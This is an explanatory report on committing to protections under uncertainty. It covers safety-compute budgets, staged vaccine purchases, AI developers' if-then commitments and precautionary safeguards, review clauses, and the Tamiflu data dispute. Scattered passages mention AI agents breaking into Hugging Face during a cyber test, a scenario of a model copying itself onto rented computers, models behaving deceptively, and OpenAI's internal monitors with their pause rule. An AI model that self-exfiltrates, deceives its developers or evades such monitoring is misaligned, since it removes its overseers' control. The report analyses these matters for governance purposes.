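Spending the budget early lowers the risk by nearly seven more points than spending it evenly. Knowledge gained early gives protection from then on, and customers lose less in the early months, when the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. By Gan's formulas, the higher early spending still lasts for most of the period, because capability grows slowly at first. In the one-cut plan, spending drops at about month 12 of 18. That plan is almost as good as the one with twelve stages and would be much easier to audit. Its opening share is a little above the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023.

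The benefit depends on how much hazard a month of safety research is assumed to remove. If it removed half as much and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, Gan's formulas imply that the constant 14.8 percent share would lower the risk only to about 66 percent. The benefit is less sensitive to the full-speed risk. Early spending lowers full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent to 13.8, 5.3 and 2.6 percent, removing close to half of the risk in each case.

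Gan also compares taking the extra computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives, but it also delays the end of the 18 months, after which the chips used for that research could serve customers. At this budget, it is better to take the computing power from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power once capability research ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

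The answer also depends on how much the laboratory already spends on research. When research's share is above about 64 percent, each point taken from it causes so little delay that research is the better source in every case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. On that basis, Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

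### Fixing the share before the science is known

A regulator setting a minimum safety share would have to choose it before anyone knew how well safety research works. Gan tests how much is lost by not knowing this, using 13 versions of the safety technology. They differ in how productive the research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in computing power, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether the danger continues after the 18 months.

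The regulator must commit to one constant division of computing power that stays within the budget and the deadline in all 13 versions. For each candidate division, Gan compares the risk in each version with the lowest risk the regulator could have achieved knowing that version was true. The regulator picks the division whose largest gap across the versions is smallest. This is minimax regret over a range of plausible cases. It avoids the failure at a price of 290 because the cases already contain probabilities.

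In the ten versions where safety work does not speed up capability research, the chosen division comes within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice at every budget tested. The regulator therefore loses almost nothing by committing early. Safety productivity affects neither when each model arrives nor what customers give up, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions fit its budget. The ranking of those divisions by risk also hardly changes from one version to another.

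In the other three versions, where safety research also advances capability, the largest gap at the 11.5 percent budget is 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed chips as soon as capability research ends, and 4.9 points if they can use none. Customers lose less from safety work that speeds up the next model, so an informed regulator would have chosen more of it.

These results suggest that a regulator with funds for one study before setting a fixed share should examine whether safety work speeds up capability research. Knowing that would eliminate the 5.9-point gap, whereas knowing whether safety research is weak would not narrow it. Gan cautions that the test assumes free and perfect answers, which real studies would not provide.

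Regret can be small even when the risk is large. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen division leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, and its regret is small only because the informed choice does almost as badly. The informed choice was also limited to constant divisions from the same list of candidates. In the main scenario, front-loading the safety work gains almost seven points over any constant share for the same loss to customers, so the form of the rule matters far more than the 0.28 points lost through ignorance.

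### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator could also limit the danger directly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options that the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 for slowing American frontier laboratories:

| Option | Example figures |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | all computing power serves customers |
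| Compute floors, or minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research |
| Delay on the models used for AI research | nine months |
| Risk ceiling judged by outside assessors | 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month |

The floors would leave capability research at most 5 percent of computing power, a tenth of its share in Gan's reference case. Even at the ceiling, risk builds up over time. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 30 months would together have a cumulative hazard of 0.9, which gives a 59 percent probability of catastrophe.

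The AI Futures Project also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading laboratories stopped. A government that fears losing its lead may therefore want to promise to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay no model by more than a year. Gan shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing a minimum value for the productivity of safety research.

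The argument uses only the most powerful model at the end of the period. In Gan's scenario, operating that model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent probability of catastrophe within a month. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for three companies together, a little looser than the AI Futures Project's example.

1. The hazard has to fall to a fifty-seventh of its unprotected level, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
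2. With every chip in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months.
4. The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 of full-speed development plus the 12 of permitted delay.

If safety research were less productive, each halving would take longer. At 0.57 of the assumed productivity (17.2 ÷ 30), the halvings would fill all 30 months, and below that no plan could keep both promises. In practice, productivity would have to be higher than 0.57 of the assumed level, because a laboratory that used every chip for safety research for 30 months could not build the final model.

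Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is 0.69 or above. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years. An 8 percent risk of catastrophe remains if productivity is 0.69. If the regulator can rule out anything below the full assumed productivity, a milder plan reduces services by 4.1 percent. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

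A government that could not establish a minimum for the research's productivity could not promise both a limit on risk and a fixed schedule, and its choice of rule would determine which one it gave up. If the laboratory slows down just enough to stay under a risk ceiling, the delay grows as productivity falls. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 at half of it and 52 at a quarter. Compute floors fix the dates, but the risk then depends on how productive the research turns out to be. If the research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the floors would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous models without learning how to control them.

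Which measurement matters therefore depends on the kind of commitment. Knowing the productivity of safety research made almost no difference to the best fixed safety share in Gan's test, but it determines whether the government can promise a ceiling combined with a deadline.

The figure of 0.57 is less precise than it looks, because it is a fraction of a number that nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to cause that drop. Reading the judgment differently would give a different productivity. The result also depends on the ceiling and the assumed full-speed risk. With the same ceiling and a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the four steps give a minimum of about 0.35.

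Gan also assumes that lessons from today's models keep their full value on stronger ones. If half of that knowledge were lost, the plan above would need higher productivity than assumed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output. The formulas reproduce the headline fall from 75 to 57.7 percent. The need for some minimum productivity follows from the model's structure and does not depend on the AI Futures Project's figures. A regulator should not use 0.57 itself as a target, because no existing test can show whether a laboratory's safety research meets it.

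## Staging the commitment with triggers and review dates

A government deciding whether to buy protection now or wait for a study can often split the purchase. Most protections have a few parts that take a long time to obtain and many that do not. A vaccine plant, for example, needs a site, permits and custom-built tanks long before it needs raw materials. If the government pays for the slow parts now and waits for the study's results before deciding on the rest, it can keep most of the speed of early buying while risking much less money.

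### The arithmetic of a staged purchase

The danger in the earlier example would cost 1,000 (in millions of pounds) if it is real, and protection bought in time costs 30 and prevents 60 percent of the loss. Suppose 5 of the 30 pays for the items with a long lead time, and a free and perfect test will show within a year whether the danger is real. The government pays 5 now. If the test finds the danger real, it pays the other 25, keeps the full 60 percent protection and loses 400. If the test finds no danger, it stops. With p as the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost is

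5 + p × (25 + 400) = 5 + 425p.

Buying everything at once costs 30 + 400p on average. Waiting for the test and then buying late protection, which prevents only 20 percent of the loss, costs 830p on average.

| Probability of the danger | Buy everything now | Wait for the test | Buy in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.0 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 2% | 38.0 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| 6% | 54.0 | 49.8 | 30.5 |
| 20% | 110.0 | 166.0 | 90.0 |
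| 50% | 230.0 | 415.0 | 217.5 |

Staging beats buying everything now at any probability short of certainty, because it saves 25 whenever the danger turns out not to be real. It beats waiting when 405p is more than 5, or p is above 1.2 percent. Buying everything now beats waiting only above 7.0 percent, so between those two figures the government should start buying protection but not yet buy all of it.

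The 5 spent on long-lead items buys an option that can be worth far more than that. At a probability of 6 percent, the government could pay up to 24.3 for those items, with 25 still to pay, and do no worse than by waiting. A two-stage contract may therefore be a good deal even if the supplier charges much more for it than for a single order.

This result assumes that the first payment preserves all the protection. If delaying the second payment reduced the share of the loss prevented from 60 percent to 40, staging would be better than waiting only if the probability of danger were above 2.4 percent, and better than buying everything now only if it were below 11 percent. If the protection were fully preserved but the test missed a real danger one time in five, and the government then withheld the second payment, buying everything now would be better than staging above a probability of about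 18 percent.

The test may also be inconclusive. By then the government has already spent the 5, so it only has to decide whether to pay 25 for a probability p of preventing a loss of 600, which is worthwhile if p is above 4.2 percent. Officials can calculate this threshold before the test and write it into the plan, for instance by promising to finish the purchase unless the test brings the probability below 4 percent. If the plan covers only a clear yes or no, they will have to improvise when the result is unclear.

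### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, laboratories confirmed about a dozen other cases, and blood tests later suggested that the virus had infected around 230 people. The virus resembled the one scientists then thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed what followed in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary.

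| Date in 1976 | What officials knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February | the virus had passed between soldiers; no spread found beyond the base | looked for more cases |
| 24 March | still no spread beyond the base | President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American and asked Congress for $135 million |
| August | winter in the southern hemisphere had brought no outbreak; insurers would not cover the manufacturers | Congress made the government liable for injury claims |
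| 1 October | still no outbreak | clinics began giving the vaccine |
| 16 December | no pandemic; reports of a paralysing illness among vaccinated people | the government suspended the programme |

By December, clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population. The illness was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases. That risk would have been small compared with the vaccine's benefit if the virus had been spreading, but it was not, so the vaccine gave people no protection they needed.

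Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Manufacturers needed an order in the spring to have vaccine by the autumn, but officials could decide later whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised the government on vaccines, preferred to stockpile the vaccine and wait. He asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds about mass vaccination, but got no clear answer.

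The officials joined the two decisions because influenza can cross a country in weeks, while clinics would have needed months to reach everyone and a vaccine takes about two weeks to work. Holding the vaccine in warehouses until an outbreak began would have protected fewer people, as in the example where staging preserves only 40 of the 60 percent.

But this argument weakened with each month that the virus did not appear. Neustadt and Fineberg found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at anything from 2 to 20 percent. If the chance was 10 percent, and a virus capable of causing a pandemic had an 80 percent chance of appearing somewhere by the end of August, then its failure to appear by that date should have lowered the probability to about 2 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.92). Officials could have decided in March what they would do if no cases appeared over the summer. Because they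 had not, nobody was obliged to reconsider when none did, and the programme continued until it was stopped because of its side effects.

### Paying for COVID-19 vaccines before the trials

In 2020, by contrast, the danger was clear but it was not known which vaccines would work. Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before they build large-scale production, because they would lose most of that investment if the vaccine failed. The US government removed much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed, signing contracts with six developers between May and August, before any had results from a large trial.

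| Developer | Value of the 2020 contract | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | authorised December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.53 billion | authorised December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion | authorised February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | authorised July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | up to $1.2 billion | never authorised, though many other countries used it |
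| Sanofi and GSK | up to $2.1 billion | never authorised |

The contracts were worth about $9.4 billion in total, not counting separate development grants, which included nearly $1 billion for Moderna. Under Pfizer's contract, unlike the others, the government would pay only for doses delivered after the regulator had authorised the vaccine, so Pfizer and its partner carried the risk of making doses nobody could use.

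Other candidates failed outright. Merck abandoned both its vaccines in January 2021 after weak early results. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that its developers dropped in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests. The European Union had ordered 225 million doses from the German company CureVac before its vaccine proved only about 48 percent effective.

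Buying several candidates was insurance against such failures. If each of six vaccines had a 40 percent chance of working, and the chances were independent, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one worked. The chances were not fully independent, because all six targeted the same surface protein of the virus, and a mistake about that protein could have made them all fail. The government did diversify across three ways of presenting the protein to the immune system.

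This saved time. Results from large trials came in November 2020, and the first doses left the factories in December, within days of authorisation. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*, estimated the worldwide benefit of adding capacity for another billion courses a year at $576 to $989 per course. The extra capacity would have completed vaccination more than four months sooner, so each month gained was worth at most about $140 billion on the lower estimate and $250 billion on the higher. These modelled figures are for capacity added in 2021, when the first factories were already running, and the earliest months were probably worth more. Even if only a tenth of the lower monthly benefit had gone to Americans, one month gained would have paid for all six contracts.

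The government bought the doses early but did not commit to using them. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50 percent of cases. This was a trigger, meaning an observation named in advance that would lead to a named step. The FDA, rather than the manufacturer, judged whether a vaccine met the threshold, and one that fell short would have gone unused. The 1976 programme had no comparable test of whether the danger still justified vaccinating people.

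### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted a similar device, the if-then commitment, which is a promise that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. At the time, he thought that even the most powerful models could not yet pose such risks. The idea resembles the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues to agree in advance which findings lead to which policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

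OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a commitment works. It tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improvement, and defines a High and a Critical level for each.

| Level | Trigger | Step |
|---|---|---|
| High | the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | safeguards against misuse before outside release; protection of the model and checks on its own behaviour before large-scale internal use |
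| Critical | without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The step comes earlier at the Critical level because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do harm from inside the laboratory, even if it is never released.

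Someone must also judge whether the trigger has been met. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people making the judgment therefore work for the firm that would pay for the triggered step, unlike the regulator that judged the vaccines. New legal requirements in California and the European Union have begun to add some outside pressure, and OpenAI (2026) published a further framework in May to explain how its practices fit them.

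The triggers also leave much to judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber triggers that developers had published. Microsoft's is met if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill, and Google's if it gives enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Two honest judges could apply either trigger to the same test results and disagree. The start-up Magic's is more exact, since one of its conditions is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had set no cyber threshold.

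Jackson and colleagues propose combining the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each link carries a probability. Testers could then update an estimate of the risk as results arrive and set the trigger at a specific value of that estimate. Many of the probabilities would be guesses, but a company that set a numerical trigger would have to reveal how much doubt it will tolerate, which it can avoid by using a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

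### When the test cannot decide

In practice, developers have mostly reached their triggers without knowing whether they had crossed them. Several have responded with precautionary activation.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell well below that threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to prepare the ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not it had shown that the model needed them, both to have them ready and to start finding their faults.

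This was a staged purchase. Anthropic paid for the parts with a long lead time before the test, and when Opus 4 did clearly better on several tests, it could switch the protections on at launch. They included:

- separate AI models, called classifiers, that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful biological information;
- rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers;
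- exemptions for vetted organisations with legitimate research needs;
- stricter security for the model's weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests and add moderate computing costs. It also said that waiting for a firm answer would have worked badly, because testing takes longer as a model approaches the threshold, which is when the company most needs the result. Anthropic ruled out the next threshold up and did not apply the stricter protections it would have required.

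OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Test results were mixed. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. On 15 hard virology questions it did no better than o3. Outside experts thought an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills, and some of the system's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Researchers have since tested novices directly in a laboratory trial.

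OpenAI argued for acting because a series of small improvements can carry a model across a threshold even if none of them looks important. Suppose each new model helps a novice 10 percent more than the last, and testers ignore any increase below 15 percent. After five models the help has grown by 61 percent, but testers have ignored every increase. A trigger should therefore compare each model with a fixed starting point. OpenAI's framework does this by defining the High level in biology relative to the tools available in 2021.

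*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security), praises the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI took the same approach with the reasoning version of GPT-5 that August.

Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in that domain. OpenAI had warned in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* the previous November that its models would probably cross the threshold soon. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required skill at discovering flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill. A model that fails any of the tests is not High, but passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High, because the simulated networks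 lack active defenders and the tests are therefore easier than real attacks.

Tests like these can rule out a danger but cannot confirm it. They still lead to a definite decision if the rule is to apply the safeguards unless the tests rule the danger out. If the company required proof of danger before acting, the tests could never trigger the safeguards.

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark that OpenAI links to that skill, it succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. A developer that keeps its safeguards ready loses little if a chance result switches them on a month early, but a chance result that delayed them would be more serious.

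### Astra and the Critical level

Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, tested the stronger trigger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A few weeks before, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in had already led OpenAI to tighten its controls.

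| Date in 2026 | Evidence on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | early tests and expert assessments too strong to rule out Critical | paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | still preliminary | reported a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | further evaluations under way | restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
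| 1 September | Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks | declared the Critical level reached |
| 3 September | safeguards judged sufficient | released Astra, with advanced cyber abilities limited to selected users |

OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a verdict, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026). It spent part of that time building a better test, because Astra had scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of known flaws but might have seen the answers in training. The new test used 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, and in this case the precaution was correct.

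The episode also shows a weakness in the trigger. The framework's halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes the specification. Its posts from August and September give no completion date for the specification, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the partial pause met the framework's terms or whether the framework allowed the restart on 28 August.

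OpenAI's rules for its internal monitoring are much more exact. Automated detectors check the behaviour of its advanced models during training and testing, and page the responsible staff if they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI states in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, even if the evidence is still unclear. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to run.

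### What precaution without a deadline does

The phrase "cannot rule out" sets no probability threshold. A company could use it to defend almost any activation, since nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance, but could also decline to act by calling a 5 percent chance remote. Stating the probability above which the company will act would prevent both problems.

Precaution can also remove the pressure to finish measuring the risk. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has met its commitment whether or not it learns that they were necessary. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to the weaker protections, but set no date for deciding. OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026, seven months after it released ChatGPT agent. The protection may well be justified, but some biologists face refusals. The company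 also learns less about how close its models are to the next level than it did about Astra, where a halt in development gave it a strong reason to find out.

Fixed triggers can also miss a danger that arrives by a route nobody wrote down. Britain's national risk register put influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations that followed made no allowance for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to criticise predict-then-act planning, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. They prefer monitor-and-adapt, a method that Dutch flood planners and the US military have used. Officials first build abilities that would help in many possible futures, then watch for agreed signposts, observations that should prompt them to revise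 the plan.

Neither if-then commitments nor signposts require anyone to predict when a danger will come. The trigger in an if-then commitment obliges the decision-maker to take a step chosen in advance, while a signpost starts a new round of planning. Signposts suit dangers that nobody understands well enough to choose the right step in advance. They are also easier to ignore, since the officials who reopen the plan may conclude that nothing needs to change.

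Mengesha and colleagues argue that triggers depend on someone being able to respond. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, a government would need to know which agency was responsible and whether it had the legal power to order a shutdown. To find such gaps, they drew up scenarios in four classes of danger and rated how much each government capability would help in each scenario. Coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, coordination qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and the power to contain a deployed model in 32 percent.

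The rankings draw on ratings of 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, and are meant to be treated as tentative. The approach is still useful for choosing the first stage of a commitment. Spending that helps under most decision rules and scenarios can begin before anyone agrees on a trigger, while expensive, specialised protections can wait for a trigger.

### Writing the review date, the expiry and the condition for stopping

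A staged commitment needs conditions for ending it as well as for starting it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends making rules for new technologies adaptive by default, through periodic reviews and studies of what a rule has achieved since it began. Whether a review has any effect depends on how the review requirement is worded. The right-hand column below continues the example of a protection that costs 30 to buy or renew.

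| Clause | Wording that obliges nobody | Wording that works |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | "We will keep the stock under review." | "The committee will decide by 1 March 2030, 18 months before the stock expires." |
| Evidence | "We will consider the latest science." | "The ministry will publish a trial of the protection by December 2029." |
| Condition for stopping | "We will stop when the risk has passed." | "We will not renew if the trial shows that it prevents less than 30 percent of the loss." |
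| Default | none | "If the committee reaches no decision by the date, the ministry will renew half the stock for one year." |

The 30 percent threshold comes from the break-even rule. If officials put the probability of the danger at 10 percent, the expected loss is 100, so renewing at a cost of 30 is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 30 percent of the loss. Writing the threshold down before the trial makes it harder for the committee to lower it after a disappointing result.

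The review date should depend on how long a replacement takes. If a stockpile lasts seven years and takes 18 months to replace, the decision has to be made within five and a half years of purchase. A year-long trial to inform that decision has to begin at least a year earlier. Officials who schedule the review for the year the stockpile expires will have to buy quickly or go without. Where the danger changes fast, as with AI models, events such as a new model or a serious incident should also bring the review forward.

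An expiry clause goes further than a review because the commitment ends unless it is renewed. This suits rules that would otherwise be hard to repeal. It is less suitable for protections with long lead times, because a lapse can undo years of work in a day. In September 2023, several powers in the main US law on pandemic preparedness expired because Congress had not renewed them, although few legislators opposed them. For a vaccine plant or a trained inspectorate, a better default is to continue the protection at a reduced level, so that inaction neither ends it nor makes it permanent.

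Triggers need review dates too. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines promises that cautious people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. It claims that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should act as if they had made the promises. The proposal is hard to apply, because anyone can invent a past promise that suits their present view, and researchers now know more about which behaviours signal serious danger. But it identifies a real risk. As models improve, people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them, and a developer can move a threshold just before reaching it. Companies do revise their policies. Anthropic did so in early 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that its framework would change.

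Banning changes to triggers would be a mistake, because a revision can be an improvement. A better rule would let a developer tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only after a fixed notice period and with published reasons, and never for a model it is already testing. Under that rule, OpenAI could have added stricter requirements for Astra in August but could not have redefined the Critical level until it had judged the model.

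## Obtaining evidence that another party holds

Triggers and review dates are useful only if the decision-maker can see the evidence they refer to. Often the company that sells the protection, or would have to pay for it, holds this evidence and decides what to publish. Britain stockpiled Tamiflu while Roche held most of the data on how well the drug worked, and independent researchers needed about four years to get the full trial reports.

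### The campaign for the Tamiflu trials

Most official claims that Tamiflu prevented serious illness came from a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s. In those trials, 27 patients with confirmed influenza went into hospital, 18 of the 1,063 who took a placebo (1.7 percent) and 9 of the 1,350 who took the drug (0.7 percent).

The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had accepted the paper's findings in its own review of the drug. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal, so the reviewers could not check them. They asked Roche for the data.

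The reviewers came to want the clinical study reports that companies write for regulators. Each runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and includes the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables of results. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes Roche's response. Roche first declined because another research group was already working on a similar analysis. It then offered data under an agreement that would have kept both the data and the agreement secret, and the reviewers refused to sign it. In December 2009, after the reviewers had voiced their doubts about the drug in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), Roche promised in the same journal to release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days".

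Roche sent about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total. Over the next two years it gave a series of reasons for not sending the rest.

| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | outsiders rarely get this much without a confidentiality agreement | Roche had promised full reports |
| August 2010 | some of the reviewers lacked independence | Roche never gave specifics when asked |
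| January 2011 | the reviewers had all the data they required | the trial protocols were missing |
| April 2011 | assessing medicines is the regulators' job | independent researchers also weigh benefits and risks |
| January 2012 | health authorities had access to the full data | the European regulator lacked full reports for at least 15 trials |

Some of Roche's requests were fair. It asked to see the reviewers' analysis plan before it discussed further trials, and Doshi and his co-authors call that reasonable. The reviewers sent the plan in December 2010 but still did not get the reports.

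In 2011 the reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) through a freedom of information request. The pages described serious adverse events that the published papers on the same trials did not report. The BMJ campaigned publicly for the rest, and in 2013 Roche relented and released its reports with personal details removed.

### How three agencies read the same trials

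Government agencies had reached different conclusions about the drug long before the release. Doshi and colleagues traced what each had relied on.

| Agency | Main evidence | Position on complications such as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, the US regulator | Roche's licensing application, which the agency analysed itself | not shown to reduce them; the label had to say so |
| EMA, the European regulator | Roche's application, without full reports for at least 15 trials | reduces them |
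| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency | apparently Kaiser's published analysis | reduces them |

The FDA knew of the trials that Kaiser had pooled. In April 2000 it cited Roche for illegally making claims that went beyond the label. Yet it never publicly challenged the CDC or the two agencies' parent department, Health and Human Services, whose pandemic plan stated that Tamiflu would reduce hospital admissions and save lives.

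The agencies disagree partly because they have different jobs. A regulator judges whether a company has proved a claim, while a public health agency has to advise doctors even without proof. That would justify the CDC in recommending the drug as a reasonable bet, but not in presenting its benefit as established.

The EMA's position is harder to defend because it had the authority to demand the missing reports and apparently did not ask for them. Doctors and ministers who took its approval to mean that someone had checked everything were mistaken and had no way to know it.

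### What the full reports showed

The Cochrane team published its new review in April 2014, together with the study reports. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, pooled 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. The main results for adults were:

| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter (6.3 days instead of 7) |
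| Hospital admission | 0.15 percentage points lower, with a range from 0.78 higher to 0.91 lower |
| Pneumonia that no X-ray had confirmed | 1 point lower |
| Nausea | 3.7 points higher |
| Vomiting | 4.6 points higher |
| Influenza with symptoms, when healthy people took the drug to prevent it | 3 points lower; 13.6 points lower in households |

Britain's 2008 business case had assumed that the drug would cut hospital admissions by 40 to 50 percent. If 1.7 percent of untreated patients go into hospital, as in Kaiser's paper, a cut of 40 percent is about 0.7 percentage points, which lies within the review's range. The trials therefore did not support the department's figure, but they could not rule it out. The review concluded that the trials do not settle whether the drug reduces complications. *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*, a timeline by Heneghan, one of the reviewers, goes further,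 stating that the drugs do not reduce pneumonia or admissions.

*Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza* (Science Media Centre, 2014), an assessment for journalists by a volunteer statistician, makes the same distinction. It finds the main conclusions justified but the evidence of psychiatric and kidney harms weak. It also criticises the team for calling the drug's benefits small without saying the same of its harms.

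### Critics, patient records and later trials

Roche published a 69-page rebuttal, and the CDC kept its recommendation. Jonathan Nguyen-Van-Tam, a British influenza specialist, and two colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that the result was unsurprising because the trials were too small and had mostly enrolled healthy people with mild illness.

Another dispute concerned which patients to count. The Cochrane team compared everyone who received the drug with everyone who received the placebo, whether or not they had influenza. Joanna Dobson and colleagues, in a 2015 analysis funded by Roche, counted only infected patients and found that the drug cut the rate of hospital admission from 1.7 to 0.6 percent. Comparing only infected patients seems natural, because an antiviral should help only people who have the virus.

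Researchers identified many infections by a fourfold rise in antibodies, and people on Tamiflu were about 8 percent less likely to show one. If the drug dampens the antibody response, researchers would miss some infected patients who took it but count similar patients on placebo. The two infected groups would then no longer be alike, and part of the difference between them might not be due to the treatment.

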